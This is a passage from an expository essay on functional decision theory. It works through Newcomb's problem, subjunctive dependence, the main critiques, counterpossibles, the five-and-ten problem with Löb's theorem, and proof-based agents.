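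In Drescher's case with the digit of pi, an agent using FDT gets the right answer if the graph she is given shows her choice having no effect on the digit, and the wrong answer otherwise. The critique *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, posted on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the theory has no content, since every recommendation rests on a claim about what would follow from a mathematical impossibility. This conclusion goes too far for an exact copy of the agent, since it is at least clear which arrows a functional theorist wants in the graph and why. The critique is harder to answer when a predictor runs a different program that usually agrees with the agent's.

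### What Joyce's theorem covers

Yudkowsky and Soares also connect FDT to a theorem that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1999. Representation theorems show that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, she chooses as though she had probabilities and utilities and maximized expected utility. Joyce's version covers the preferences and judgments of likelihood an agent holds when she supposes something, such as that she performs a given act. It does not specify what supposing an act involves. According to Joyce, evidential and causal theorists agree about how to value prospects and disagree about "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated".

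FDT takes the option Joyce left open. An FDT agent supposes that her function returns *a*, works out how likely each outcome would then be, and weighs the outcomes as any other expected utility maximizer would. If she has a graph, Pearl's operator gives her a proper probability distribution for each supposition, so the theorem plausibly applies. The theorem shows that FDT belongs to the same family as its rivals and needs no new account of value.

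However, the theorem covers the causal, evidential and FDT suppositions equally well, so it gives no reason to prefer FDT's. It also does not supply the missing graph. Joyce himself defends causal decision theory and holds that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality.

### Newcomb's problem in full

To compare the rules, Yudkowsky and Soares follow three agents: Eve, who is evidential, Carl, who is causal, and Fiona, who is functional. As before, the evidential agent takes one box and the causal agent takes both. Fiona uses this graph, in which the payoff depends on her act and on box B:

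Act ← FDT(P, G) → Prediction → Box B

The prediction also depends on whether the predictor gets it right, which she does with probability 0.99.

Fiona first sets FDT(P, G) to "one box". Her act becomes one-boxing, the predictor foresees it with probability 0.99, and box B is full with the same probability:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

She then sets FDT(P, G) to "both". Now the predictor fills box B only if she makes a mistake:

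0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990 = $11,000

Fiona takes one box. Eve calculates the same totals, but only if she initially thinks both acts are possible. Fiona can start with any probabilities for her own acts, because setting the variable overrides them.

The predictor doesn't need to be nearly this good. Let *q* be her accuracy, the same for one-boxers as for two-boxers. One-boxing is better when

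*q* × 1,000,000 > (1 − *q*) × 1,001,000 + *q* × 1,000

The right-hand side simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*q*, so the condition becomes 2,000,000*q* > 1,001,000, or *q* > 0.5005. At exactly 50.05%, both options have an expected value of $500,500. In general, if box B may hold *M* dollars and box A holds *k*, the threshold is ½ + *k*/(2*M*), which approaches ½ as *M* grows relative to *k*.

Eve has the same threshold, but for Fiona it applies only to accuracy that comes from modelling her decision function. The critique on LessWrong describes a predictor who looks at something else about the player, such as whether she had a professor who two-boxed. Even if that method worked 99% of the time, Fiona's graph would have no arrow from her function to the prediction. The box would be equally likely to be full whether she imagined one-boxing or two-boxing, so she would take both boxes, as Carl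 does. Fiona therefore needs to know how the predictor works as well as how often it is right. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the predictor works from an accurate representation of the agent, so they can write 0.99 into her graph.

### If the box is almost certainly full

Fiona can follow her own reasoning. Before she acts, she is nearly sure that she will take one box, and therefore about 99% sure that box B is full. So it may seem that she should change her mind at the last moment and take both. If the probability of a full box stays at 0.99, two-boxing is worth

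0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000

which is $1,000 more than she expects from one box.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Fiona has no reason to keep the probability of a full box at 0.99. She expects a full box because she expects her function to return "one box". When she considers taking both boxes, she sets that output to "both", and the probability drops to 0.01. Similarly, they argue, someone who supposes that Fermat's last theorem is false should also expect elliptic curves, which Andrew Wiles used to prove the theorem, to have different properties.

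A causal theorist won't be satisfied, since this reply builds hypotheticals by a method she rejects. But her objection also depends on her own method. It holds the contents of the box fixed while the act varies, which is Carl's calculation with 0.99 as the probability of a full box. This shows that Fiona's choice is wrong by the causal rule, but not that Fiona's own rule is unstable. However sure Fiona becomes that she will take one box, her two hypotheticals stay the same and she still prefers one-boxing.

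### When the three rules agree

Evidential and causal theory agree when the act is correlated with other things only because it causes them. Yudkowsky and Soares extend this condition to FDT, with one permitted exception: the node for the agent's decision function, which determines the act. When the condition holds,

E(V | *a*) = E(V | do(*a*)) = E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = *a*))

and all three agents do the same thing. The student deciding whether to study is in this position if nobody is predicting her and her decision is not a sign of some hidden talent that would help her pass anyway.

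The equation leaves out observations. The umbrella case shows that a functional agent who has observed something may calculate totals that differ from a causal agent's and still rank the acts in the same order.

The condition is also sufficient but not necessary for agreement. If Newcomb's predictor were right 50.02% of the time, the condition would fail, because her predictions would correlate with the agent's act without being effects of it. Eve and Fiona would still join Carl in taking both boxes, because 50.02% is below the threshold for taking only one. Disagreement requires a correlation that the act does not cause and that is strong enough to outweigh the other things at stake.

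### Two misreadings

In Fiona's graph, an arrow runs from her decision function to a prediction that the predictor made before Fiona chose. The arrow means only that the prediction would be different if the function had a different output, a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Some readers think the arrow means that her choice sends a signal into the past, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny this. Fiona agrees with Carl about physics, including that information cannot travel backwards in time, and the predictor filled the box because of what she already knew about Fiona. Levinstein and Soares add that subjunctive dependence has no direction in time, so the predictor could even have made her forecast before the agent was born.

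The LessWrong entry on functional decision theory applies this rule to a perfect predictor. Only two outcomes are then possible, since either the agent takes one box and the predictor foresaw it, or she takes both and the predictor foresaw that. Fiona compares the two and picks the better one, without expecting her decision to fill an empty box.

Levinstein and Soares explain in a footnote that FDT recommends acts, as CDT and EDT do, and that the agent considers changes to her algorithm's output only to find the best act. Reading FDT as telling people which decision theory they should have is therefore another mistake. The LessWrong critique insists that decision theory is about which decisions are rational, not which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. This complaint may apply to the arguments for FDT that compare how different kinds of agent fare, but it does not apply to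 the rule itself. MacAskill observes that, strictly speaking, FDT assesses the outputs of algorithms, not acts. But when an agent does whatever her function returns, the best output and the best act are the same.

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a variant, FDT′, in which the agent does compare different decision functions. She goes through a list of functions, works out how well she would do if she decided by each one, and copies the behaviour of the best. The variant is attractive because she would no longer have to suppose that a function returns something it doesn't.

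Newcomb's problem shows why the variant fails to avoid this. Let *d* be the procedure the agent actually uses, which searches the list. The predictor forecasts what *d* will do. If the agent imagines using another function *f* while the predictor still forecasts *d* correctly, the prediction may no longer match what she does. To keep the two matched, she has to imagine the predictor forecasting as though *d* behaved like *f*, which requires her to suppose that *d* returns something other than its actual output.

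## Subjunctive dependence and what counts as the same decision function

When an FDT agent considers a possible action, she imagines changes to whatever subjunctively depends on her decision function's output and holds everything else fixed. FDT's advice therefore depends on what counts as subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the relation mainly through examples, and much of the criticism of FDT concerns cases that these examples do not settle.

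### Calculators, a scribe and a coincidence

Yudkowsky and Soares return to the example of two distant calculators, which this time compute 6288 + 1048 and both display 7336. They say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. The calculators may differ in design, but both displays would change if the sum were different.

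The two calculators' displays would match even without a shared history. Any two calculators on Earth go back to many of the same events, but the match would hold even if the second calculator were on the far side of the universe, where aliens had discovered arithmetic for themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether functions exist as objects in their own right. For simplicity, they describe both machines as depending on a function, but they could have said instead that the machines depend on each other.

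Subjunctive dependence can run both ways, though causation usually does not. "If I chose this, my simulation would too" and "if my simulation chose this, I would too" can both be true. By contrast, a commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* observes that if one event causes another, the second does not cause the first.

Even so, Yudkowsky and Soares count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. Suppose a scribe in Paris reads the answer on one of the calculators and writes it down. The display causes her note, and the note also depends subjunctively on the display, because she would have written a different answer if the calculator had shown one. A functional agent therefore considers the ordinary effects of an act, as a causal agent does.

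Two things can be correlated without being subjunctively dependent. Suppose a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. Someone who knew that the colours matched could infer one from the other, just as she could infer one display from the other when both calculators perform the same calculation. But if the Paris calculator had been green, the Tokyo one would still be pink, whereas if the calculation had a different result, both displays would be different.

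### Sorting predictors by their methods

How a predictor works determines whether its forecast of an agent's choice would have been different if the agent's function had returned a different output.

| How the predictor works | Does her forecast depend on the function's output? |
|---|---|
| She runs an exact copy of the agent | Yes, because the copy returns whatever the function returns |
| She reads the agent's code and proves what it will do | Yes, because a sound proof that the agent takes one box is impossible if the function returns "both" |
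| She uses an approximate mental model | In part, to the extent that the model follows the agent's reasoning |
| She looks up the agent's past choices | Only if the same function produced them in relevantly similar situations |
| She applies the rate for a group, such as a nationality | Usually not |
| She tests for a gene or brain trait | Not if she relies on a known correlation between the trait and the choice |

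Yudkowsky and Soares have the first three methods in mind. Their predictor's representation of the agent could be a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. The agent then has, in effect, a twin inside the predictor's mind.

A prediction based on an agent's track record may or may not subjunctively depend on her current decision function. Suppose a predictor saw her take one box last month and expects her to do so again. If she faced the same problem then, with the same beliefs and the same way of deciding, the same function produced that choice. When she imagines her function returning "both", she should therefore imagine a different record and a different forecast. But if she chose by habit then and has only since begun to reason by FDT, a different process produced the record, and it does not depend on what she decides now.

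The example for the fifth method comes from the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, which imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. An agent's decision has no bearing on whether she is Scottish. Abram Demski replied that her decision may still have a bearing on what Scots tend to do. For example, 10% of Scots might have read a fairy tale as children that led both them and her to take two boxes. If she imagines deciding differently, she should perhaps imagine those readers deciding differently too.

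Whether this matters depends on how the predictor uses the rate. Suppose she fills the box for a Scot whenever more than half of Scots take one box. If 45% do, and the readers of the fairy tale switch to taking one box, the figure rises to 55% and she fills the box. If only 30% do, the same switch raises the figure to 40% and the box stays empty. Demski thought such a link would be weak and might well not change the forecast.

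In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) draws an FDT agent's graph for a version of the smoking problem that involves genes. In this graph, the agent's decision function affects only whether she smokes. Topper points out that FDT recommends the same act as causal decision theory whenever only the agent's own act depends on her decision function. The agent therefore smokes, and she would also take both boxes if a predictor had filled them based on a gene test.

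The last row has an exception. In Yudkowsky's chewing gum case, the gene determines which computation a person's brain runs. A predictor could test for such a gene and then work out for herself what that computation returns. She would use the test to identify which function to study, but her forecast would depend on the function's output.

### How much dependence is enough

Many predictors would presumably mix these methods. Suppose that, with probability *d*, the predictor correctly computes the agent's function and fills box B if it returns "one box". Otherwise she ignores the function and fills the box at a fixed rate *b*. In the functional agent's hypotheticals, the chance of a full box is then

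*d* + (1 − *d*)*b* if her function returns "one box", and

(1 − *d*)*b* if it returns "both".

One-boxing is better when

1,000,000 × [*d* + (1 − *d*)*b*] > 1,000,000 × (1 − *d*)*b* + 1,000

The terms in *b* cancel, leaving 1,000,000*d* > 1,000, or *d* > 0.001. For example, if *d* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.6, the box is full with probability 0.68 in the one-boxing hypothetical and 0.48 in the two-boxing hypothetical. One-boxing is worth $680,000 and two-boxing $481,000, so the agent should one-box even though the predictor ignores her reasoning four times out of five.

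This agrees with the accuracy threshold of 50.05% in the standard problem. If *b* is one half, the predictor is right with probability *d* + (1 − *d*)/2, which is 50.05% when *d* is 0.001 and 99% when *d* is 0.98.

But accuracy alone can mislead, as in the case of the predictor who looked at a player's professors. Suppose half the players are Scots and half are English, and that 90% of the Scots take one box, as do 10% of the English. One predictor fills the box for every Scot and for nobody else. Another computes the player's function with probability 0.8 and otherwise tosses a fair coin. Both are right 90% of the time. Now consider an agent who does not know her own nationality and whose decision has no bearing on how other Scots choose.

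| | Forecaster who goes by nationality | Forecaster who usually computes the function |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chance of a full box if the function returns "one box" | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of a full box if it returns "both" | 50% | 10% |
| Value of one-boxing | $500,000 | $900,000 |
| Value of two-boxing | $501,000 | $101,000 |

The functional agent takes both boxes from the first forecaster and one box from the second. An evidential agent takes one box from either. If she one-boxes in the first case, she is 90% likely to be a Scot, so she calculates the same $900,000 and $101,000 as in the second. (Once she learns her nationality, she knows whether the first forecaster filled the box, and she takes both as well.)

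FDT can apply even when no one has an exact copy of the agent. With these stakes, a one in five hundred chance that the predictor has worked out her function is enough for FDT to recommend one-boxing. A predictor's good record is not enough by itself, since FDT recommends taking both boxes with the first forecaster, whose record is as good as the second's.

The agent still has to estimate *d*, and nobody has yet supplied a general method for detecting such dependences. Demski suggested that exact copies might be an easy case. A robot that repeatedly plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact simulation of itself would see the other player switch moves whenever it does. It might more easily conclude that it controls the copy than that the two run on separate computers. However, Demski thought that ordinary tests for causes would give this result only by an "unprincipled accident", because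 they were not designed for uncertainty about logic.

### Same answers, same methods

Setting *d* also requires deciding when a predictor counts as computing the agent's function. A decision function maps beliefs, goals and observations to acts, so two agents can have the same function while reasoning by different steps, just as one calculator might add column by column and another by counting up.

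A single matching answer does not make two functions the same. A machine that prints 7336 for every input matches the calculators on 6288 + 1048, but it would still print 7336 if the sum were different.

Agreement on every input may not be enough either. Suppose somebody fills in a table of situations and acts by rolling dice, and by luck every entry matches what the agent would do. As a mapping, the table is identical to her decision function, so by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition its entries depend on that function. By the standard of the pink calculators they don't, because the dice would have fallen the same way whatever her function returned. If a clerk had instead filled in the table by working out what the agent would do, the entries would depend on her function by either standard. How a system arrives at its answers therefore seems to matter, and defining a function as a mapping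 leaves that out.

Another party's act can depend on an agent's decision function even if the two never produce the same answers. It is enough that the agent's function appears somewhere in the other party's reasoning. For example, if someone works out what an agent will do and then does the opposite, his act depends on her function. The same is true of a predictor, whose own act is to put money in a box or leave it empty.

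Approximate copies are harder to handle. In Levinstein and Soares's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent reasons that her twin is running "a close approximation" of her algorithm and so will do as she does. They acknowledge that a full statement of FDT needs a notion of similarity between algorithms, and leave developing one for future work.

Some obvious measures of similarity fail. Two programs could differ in only one line of code and still give opposite answers to Newcomb's problem, or agree on 99% of all problems but differ on the one at hand. The agent needs the probability that the other program's output in this situation would change along with hers. That is much the same quantity as *d*, so a measure of overall similarity could at best help estimate it.

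### Same inputs

Copies of an agent can reasonably act differently if they know different things, since FDT(P, G, *x*) and FDT(P, G, *y*) are separate variables.

Taken literally, this would mean that almost no two agents share a variable, since even two copies in different rooms see slightly different things. Topper avoids this by letting *x* contain only information relevant to the problem. Time and place count only if they affect the payoffs, so two copies in matching rooms have the same input. He also allows an output to be a random act. If two copies both decide to toss a coin, one may cooperate while the other defects, but their function returned "toss a coin" in both cases.

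Someone still has to judge which differences are relevant. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, raised a related problem in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose the function returns one act in problem P and another in P′. When the agent imagines a different output for P, should she hold the output for P′ fixed? If not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

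But holding every other output fixed would be odd too. An agent who imagines taking both boxes when box A contains $1,000 can hardly imagine that she would still leave box A behind if it contained $1,001. Outputs in closely related problems should presumably change together. If so, a predictor who had studied the agent's choice with $1,001 in the box would have learned something that depends on her choice with $1,000. Neither the 2017 paper nor the 2020 paper contains a rule for which outputs should change together.

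### Who else is running it

An agent could also describe the function narrowly, as the way she herself decides, or broadly, as the way anyone who follows FDT decides. Schwarz reads the theory in the broad way. He argues that if FDT recommended two-boxing, every FDT agent in history would take two boxes, so an agent who follows FDT has to consider what all of them would do.

He illustrates the result with a case called Procreation. An agent is certain that having children would make her miserable, but she values existing even if she is miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant chance that she would never have been born, so FDT recommends having them.

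For a rough calculation, let a happy life be worth 100 to her, a miserable one 50, and never existing 0. Let *r* be the probability that she would not exist if the function returned "no children". Having children has an expected value of 50, and not having them has an expected value of 100 × (1 − *r*). If *r* is more than one half, she should have children, even though she has already been born and nothing she does can change that.

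The formula offers a partial defence. Her father had his own beliefs, observations and preferences, so his choice was FDT's output for a different model and a different *x*. She needs to treat his choice as dependent on hers only if those differences are irrelevant to the problem. But Schwarz stipulates that the two faced the same choice, and a functional theorist who ignores small differences between an agent and her twin needs to explain why such differences matter here.

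Schwarz asks why the agent should not suppose something narrower, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". Because this claim about one person is contingent, the agent could suppose it without imagining a mathematical falsehood. A predictor who had studied her would still have forecast A, while her father's choice could stay as it was. It is less clear what she should then suppose about a twin in another room, who, like her father, is a separate person. Yudkowsky and Soares get cooperation by treating the twin's act as another output of the same function.

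### When a small change flips the advice

MacAskill thinks FDT distinguishes between predictors in the wrong way. In his view, the vast majority of ways to predict someone's choice involve neither running nor representing her algorithm. If so, FDT would recommend taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory. He doubts that this appeal depends on whether the predictor runs a simulation or uses some other method.

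Defenders mostly accepted the advice and denied that it was a fault. Vaniver, who worked at MIRI and had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, wrote in a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that if a predictor uses features the agent can't control by her choice, such as her nationality, she might as well take the extra $1,000. Demski proposed separating "evidential" Newcomb problems, where the choice is only a sign of the prediction, from "functional" ones, where the prediction depends on the choice.

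Demski conceded that theories of this kind may take both boxes too often. Formal toy versions fail in Agent Simulates Predictor problems, where the agent can work out the prediction by simulating the predictor. He treated handling such cases as a requirement for a future account of dependence.

How much MacAskill's objection matters depends on why someone favours one-boxing. If her only reason is that one-boxers leave with more money, she should also favour it when the predictor goes by nationality, but FDT recommends two-boxing there. If she one-boxes because she thinks the prediction depends on how she decides, FDT's recommendations fit her reasoning in both cases.

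MacAskill also objects that a trivial change can flip FDT's advice. In his example, a physical process S, such as a lesion, inclines people to take one box and also determines whether box B is full. If S acts on the box directly, the link is a mere regularity and FDT recommends taking both boxes. If instead another agent examines S, sees that it will make someone a one-boxer, and puts the million in her box, MacAskill presumes that FDT would recommend taking one box. He finds it arbitrary that involving another agent should matter so much. He then imagines a series of processes, each slightly more complicated and more like a predictor than the last. On FDT, a tiny physical difference at some point in the series would have to change what the agent ought to do.

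Vaniver disputed the first of these cases. In the simplest graph he could draw, S is upstream of the agent's decision, so imagining a different decision doesn't change S. It also doesn't change the forecast of someone who only examines S, so the agent should take both boxes in either version. As with the gene test, the advice changes only if the observer also works out what the agent's function returns.

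Vaniver answered the point about the series of processes by saying that any rule for picking the best option produces sudden switches. For example, a traveller choosing between two hotels on price will switch at some point if the cheaper one's price gradually rises. Demski added that causal decision theory also switches suddenly, since a slight change in the probability of one causal structure can change the theory's recommendation.

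The calculation with *d* supports them. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000*d* − 1,000 dollars more than two-boxing, so two-boxing is better by $100 at *d* = 0.0009 and one-boxing is better by $100 at *d* = 0.0011. A slight change in the predictor changes which act is better only when the two are worth nearly the same, so choosing wrongly in those cases costs little.

This answer assumes that dependence comes in degrees along MacAskill's series. That might be because each process tracks the agent's function slightly more reliably than the last, or because the agent grows more confident that the process computes it. But such confidence makes sense only if there is a fact about whether the process computes her function, and MacAskill's last objection is that there is no such fact.

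### Which function a machine computes

Suppose a foreign calculator is just like an ordinary one, except that it displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. For 6288 + 1048 it displays −7336. If the minus sign has its usual meaning there, the calculator computes the sum and returns its negative. If people there write positive numbers with a minus sign, it computes the same function as an ordinary calculator. MacAskill argues that no further fact decides between these readings. The same would hold for a predictor's simulation, so whether she has run the agent's algorithm, and therefore FDT's advice, would depend on how someone chooses to read the symbols.

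One commenter replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning a fixed translation turns every display of one into the matching display of the other. Their labels therefore don't matter. An agent who outputs "one-box" while her simulation outputs "une boîte" can compare the result of that pair with the result of "two-box" and "deux boîtes". The two systems may differ in weight, speed and power consumption, but these differences don't affect whether the money is in the box.

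The reply works for the foreign calculator. If 6288 + 1048 were 7337, the calculator would display −7337, however people read the sign. Its display depends on the sum even if it computes a different function, and FDT requires only that dependence.

MacAskill anticipated part of this reply and said the same trouble would affect any account of how the output of one process depends on another. His stronger argument draws on an older puzzle about which physical systems carry out which computations. On most accounts, a system performs a computation if some mapping pairs its physical states with the computation's steps, and a great many such mappings exist. For instance, if a stone's temperatures at noon, one o'clock and two o'clock are mapped to 6288, 1048 and 7336, then under that mapping the stone has added the first two numbers to get the third.

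A defender could require the mapping to be fixed in advance and to work for every input. The foreign calculator passes this test with one simple translation, while the stone fails because a different sum would need a new set of labels. The requirement fits subjunctive dependence, which concerns what would happen if an output were different. But it may still admit unwanted matches. MacAskill imagines that some process in the American economy happens to have the same structure as the agent's function. To consider a different output, the agent would then have to imagine a different economy as well, and the difference in the economy could outweigh the stakes of her actual choice.

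Demski agreed that this was one of the main obstacles, and that a successful account must not have this consequence. He offered two reasons for carrying on without such an account. First, other subjects need the same facts. Anyone who thinks that an organism's suffering depends on the computations inside it already assumes that there is a fact about which computations those are. But this reason only works for people who hold that view of the mind.

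Second, he suggested treating the dependences as subjective, as Bayesians treat probabilities. The agent would not have to discover the one correct graph, and an accidental match in the economy would matter only if her own graph contained it. Two agents in the same situation could then receive different advice because they had drawn different graphs. This may not bother someone who is building an agent and can choose its graph, but MacAskill wants a theory of what it is rational to do, so for him the original complaint would remain.

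## Supposing that a function had a different output

Fiona chooses one box after comparing two hypotheticals, one where her decision function returns "one box" and one where it returns "both". A function's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so only one of these hypotheticals is possible. An agent with ten options has to consider nine impossible hypotheticals, and FDT works only if each one has definite consequences that the agent can compare.

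### When everything follows

Philosophers call a conditional that begins with an impossibility a counterpossible. On the standard account of counterfactuals, which goes back to Stalnaker and Lewis, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in the possible worlds most similar to ours where A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so C is false in none of them and the conditional is true whatever C is.

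This would make FDT's rule useless. Suppose Fiona's function returns "one box". It is then true that if it returned "both" she would get $1,001,000, and equally true that she would get nothing. She can't give two-boxing an expected utility, because every payoff follows from it. Ordinary logic is no help, since a contradiction implies every statement. (Logicians call this explosion.)

Yet people seem to tell good counterpossibles from bad ones. "If 6288 + 1048 were 7337, a working calculator would display 7337" sounds right, but it sounds wrong if the displayed number is changed to 12. Some philosophers, including Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno, therefore argue that not all counterpossibles are trivially true. The usual proposal is to add impossible worlds, where some logical or mathematical truths fail, and evaluate the conditional in the ones most similar to ours.

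Using impossible worlds allows a counterpossible to be false, but whether it is false depends entirely on the measure of similarity. Box B is full in some of the impossible worlds where Fiona's function returns "both", and empty in others. To count the worlds with an empty box as more similar to ours, a theorist must already know that the prediction should change along with the function's output, which is information that Fiona's graph was supposed to contain.

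Reasoning from the supposition with everything the agent knows also fails. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* gives an example from his exchange with Drescher. An agent has seven options, and option *i* is worth *i*. She works out that option 7 is worth 7 and then supposes that she picks option 6. She knows that she always picks the best option, so option 6 must be worth at least 7. But it is worth 6, and from this contradiction she can infer anything. A timeless agent avoids the contradiction because she sets her output in a graph instead of drawing inferences from that output.

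### The five and ten problem

An agent without a graph can go wrong even when nobody is predicting it. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a program that has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, with money as its only goal.

The agent's program, A, spends some time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if A returns 5 the payoff is *x*, and if A returns 10 the payoff is *y*", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. A second program, the universe, gives a payoff equal to A's output. Each program can refer to the other's code by quining.

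It looks as though A should find no such proof and take the $10. But if it searches for long enough it takes the $5, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. With □P for "P is provable", this is

□(□P → P) → □P

In the following argument, let P be the statement "if A returns 5, the payoff is 5, and if A returns 10, the payoff is 0".

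1. Suppose P is provable. Given enough time, A finds a proof.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, A returns 5 and the payoff is 5. The first half of P is therefore true.
3. A does not return 10. In ordinary logic an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the second half of P is true too.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 to 3 used only the code of the two programs, so the formal system can prove this as well.
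5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
6. A finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step of the proof is correct, and P is true. The agent has proved that taking the $10 would bring it nothing, which is true only because it doesn't take the $10. The agent also has an easy proof that the $10 bill pays $10, but its program acts only on proofs that favour the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P spurious, and point out that further thought won't correct it, because the agent's own behaviour makes the conclusion true.

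A contributor to *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* challenges step 4, arguing that P might be provable even if A's search doesn't reach the proof, in which case A couldn't show that it would act on the proof. This objection is fair for a short search, but Andrew Critch published a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length in 2016, and Demski and Garrabrant claim the result only for a search that is long enough.

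The program also favours the $5 bill by design, since it takes the $10 only when it finds no proof. A program that treated the bills equally would act on the first proof it found about both. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the $10, because the sensible proof is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer when the universe becomes harder to predict. If a programmer replaced the universe with one that used a much longer calculation to pay the same amounts, the program might find a spurious proof first.

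Making the agent slightly unsure of its own action doesn't help much either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent who almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged her circuits. She can calculate what to expect if she goes right, but she expects to be insane in that case and to suffer the consequences. If that is why she always goes left, she is avoiding going right for a bad reason.

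### Blocking the spurious proof

One repair is the "chicken rule", under which an agent immediately takes any act it proves it will not take. Suppose A follows this rule and the system proves that returning 10 would pay 0. The universe's code shows that returning 10 would pay 10, so the system can prove that A does not return 10. The rule then makes A return 10, and the system can prove that too. A consistent system can't prove both, so it can't contain the spurious proof. The drawbacks are that A has to look for proofs about its own behaviour before doing anything else, and would take a terrible option if its axioms were inconsistent.

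*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. Löb's theorem needs self-reference and three assumptions about belief (or provability): an agent who believes an implication and its first part also believes the second part, an agent who believes something believes that she believes it, and an agent believes whatever the logic proves. Standard logics of knowledge include all three and also assume that whatever an agent knows is true. That extra assumption supplies the premise of Löb's theorem for every statement, so once sentences can refer to themselves, the logic proves everything. The paper presents two logics that avoid this result. Such a logic could block step 5, but "if A returns 10 the payoff is 0" would still be true, in the logician's sense of "if", of any agent that took the $5, so the agent would still need a better meaning for "if".

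*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes a method of this kind. The agent numbers its decisions, and for each act it considers a copy of itself that is identical except that it performs that act at the current decision. If the agent can prove which copy would do best, it does what that copy does. The agent doesn't have to suppose anything impossible, because each copy is a different program, and the copy that takes the $10 does get $10.

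The proposal resembles FDT′, Yudkowsky and Soares's variant in which the agent imagines deciding by another function, and it faces the same difficulty in Newcomb's problem. The predictor studied the original program, so the agent must still suppose that this program returned a different output to reach the one-box answer.

Someone who writes down a decision problem doesn't notice this difficulty, because she can describe the world with the agent left out and then try different agents in it. Demski and Garrabrant observe that most of the work is in separating the agent from the rest of the world. An agent inside the problem can't tell which parts of the world count as itself, or whether they include the model in the predictor's head.

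### Agents that act on proofs

If the agent could prove what follows from each of its possible outputs, it would not need a graph. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, build a version of Dai's updateless theory on this idea. They treat the environment as a program that computes the outcome. Their agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome *o* it goes through its options, and it returns the first option *a* for which it can prove, in the standard axioms of arithmetic, "if A returns *a*, the outcome is *o*". (The options are whole policies, but when there is nothing to observe a policy is just an act.)

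In Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, the agent first looks for a proof that some act leads to $1,001,000, and finds none. It then looks for a proof that some act leads to $1,000,000. Since the predictor's program computes what A returns, the agent can prove that returning "one box" leads to $1,000,000, so it takes one box. The agent doesn't need to be told that the predictor contains a copy of it, but it has to identify the copy in the course of the proof, even if the copy is written in another programming language.

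This agent also takes the $10 bill. It starts with the best outcome and tries to prove that taking the $5 would pay $10. If it found a proof, it would take the $5 and get only $5, which would make the axioms inconsistent. Assuming the axioms are consistent, it finds no such proof, so it moves on to the $10 bill, proves that taking it pays $10, and takes it. The agent avoids the earlier program's failure because it acts only on a proof that the option it takes is good, whereas the earlier program could act on a proof that the other option was bad and then never try that option.

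Soares and Fallenstein report a 2014 result by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showing that the point is general. If the agent could prove that it would not choose some option, then by the principle of explosion it could also prove that choosing this option leads to the best outcome. It would then choose the option, contradicting the first proof. If arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists, and the agent picks the best option for which it can prove an outcome.

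The guarantee covers only an agent reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein apply the same procedure to a program that always returns "Low", in an environment that pays 3 for "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low". One can easily prove that the program never returns "Medium". By the principle of explosion, it follows that if the program did return "Medium", the payoff would be 3. The procedure may then recommend "Medium". Soares and Fallenstein ask whether it makes sense to say what such a program could have chosen, or whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

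The procedure also requires a way to tell whether a proof exists, which no computer has. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best choice, not a practical method. A greater limitation is that the outcomes of many choices can't be proved. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, for example, the agent can't prove what box B contains and needs probabilities instead.

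### Probabilities for unproved claims

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT, in which the agent conditions on the output of her function and picks the act *a* that maximizes

E(V | FDT(P, *x*) = *a*)

An ideally coherent agent is certain what her function returns, so conditioning on any other output is undefined because that output has probability zero. An agent who hasn't yet worked out what her function returns could give each output some probability. In 2016, researchers at MIRI published a method called logical induction that supplies such probabilities. It works like a market in mathematical claims. Computer programs trade contracts that pay $1 if a claim is true, and the price of a contract serves as the claim's probability. The method sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

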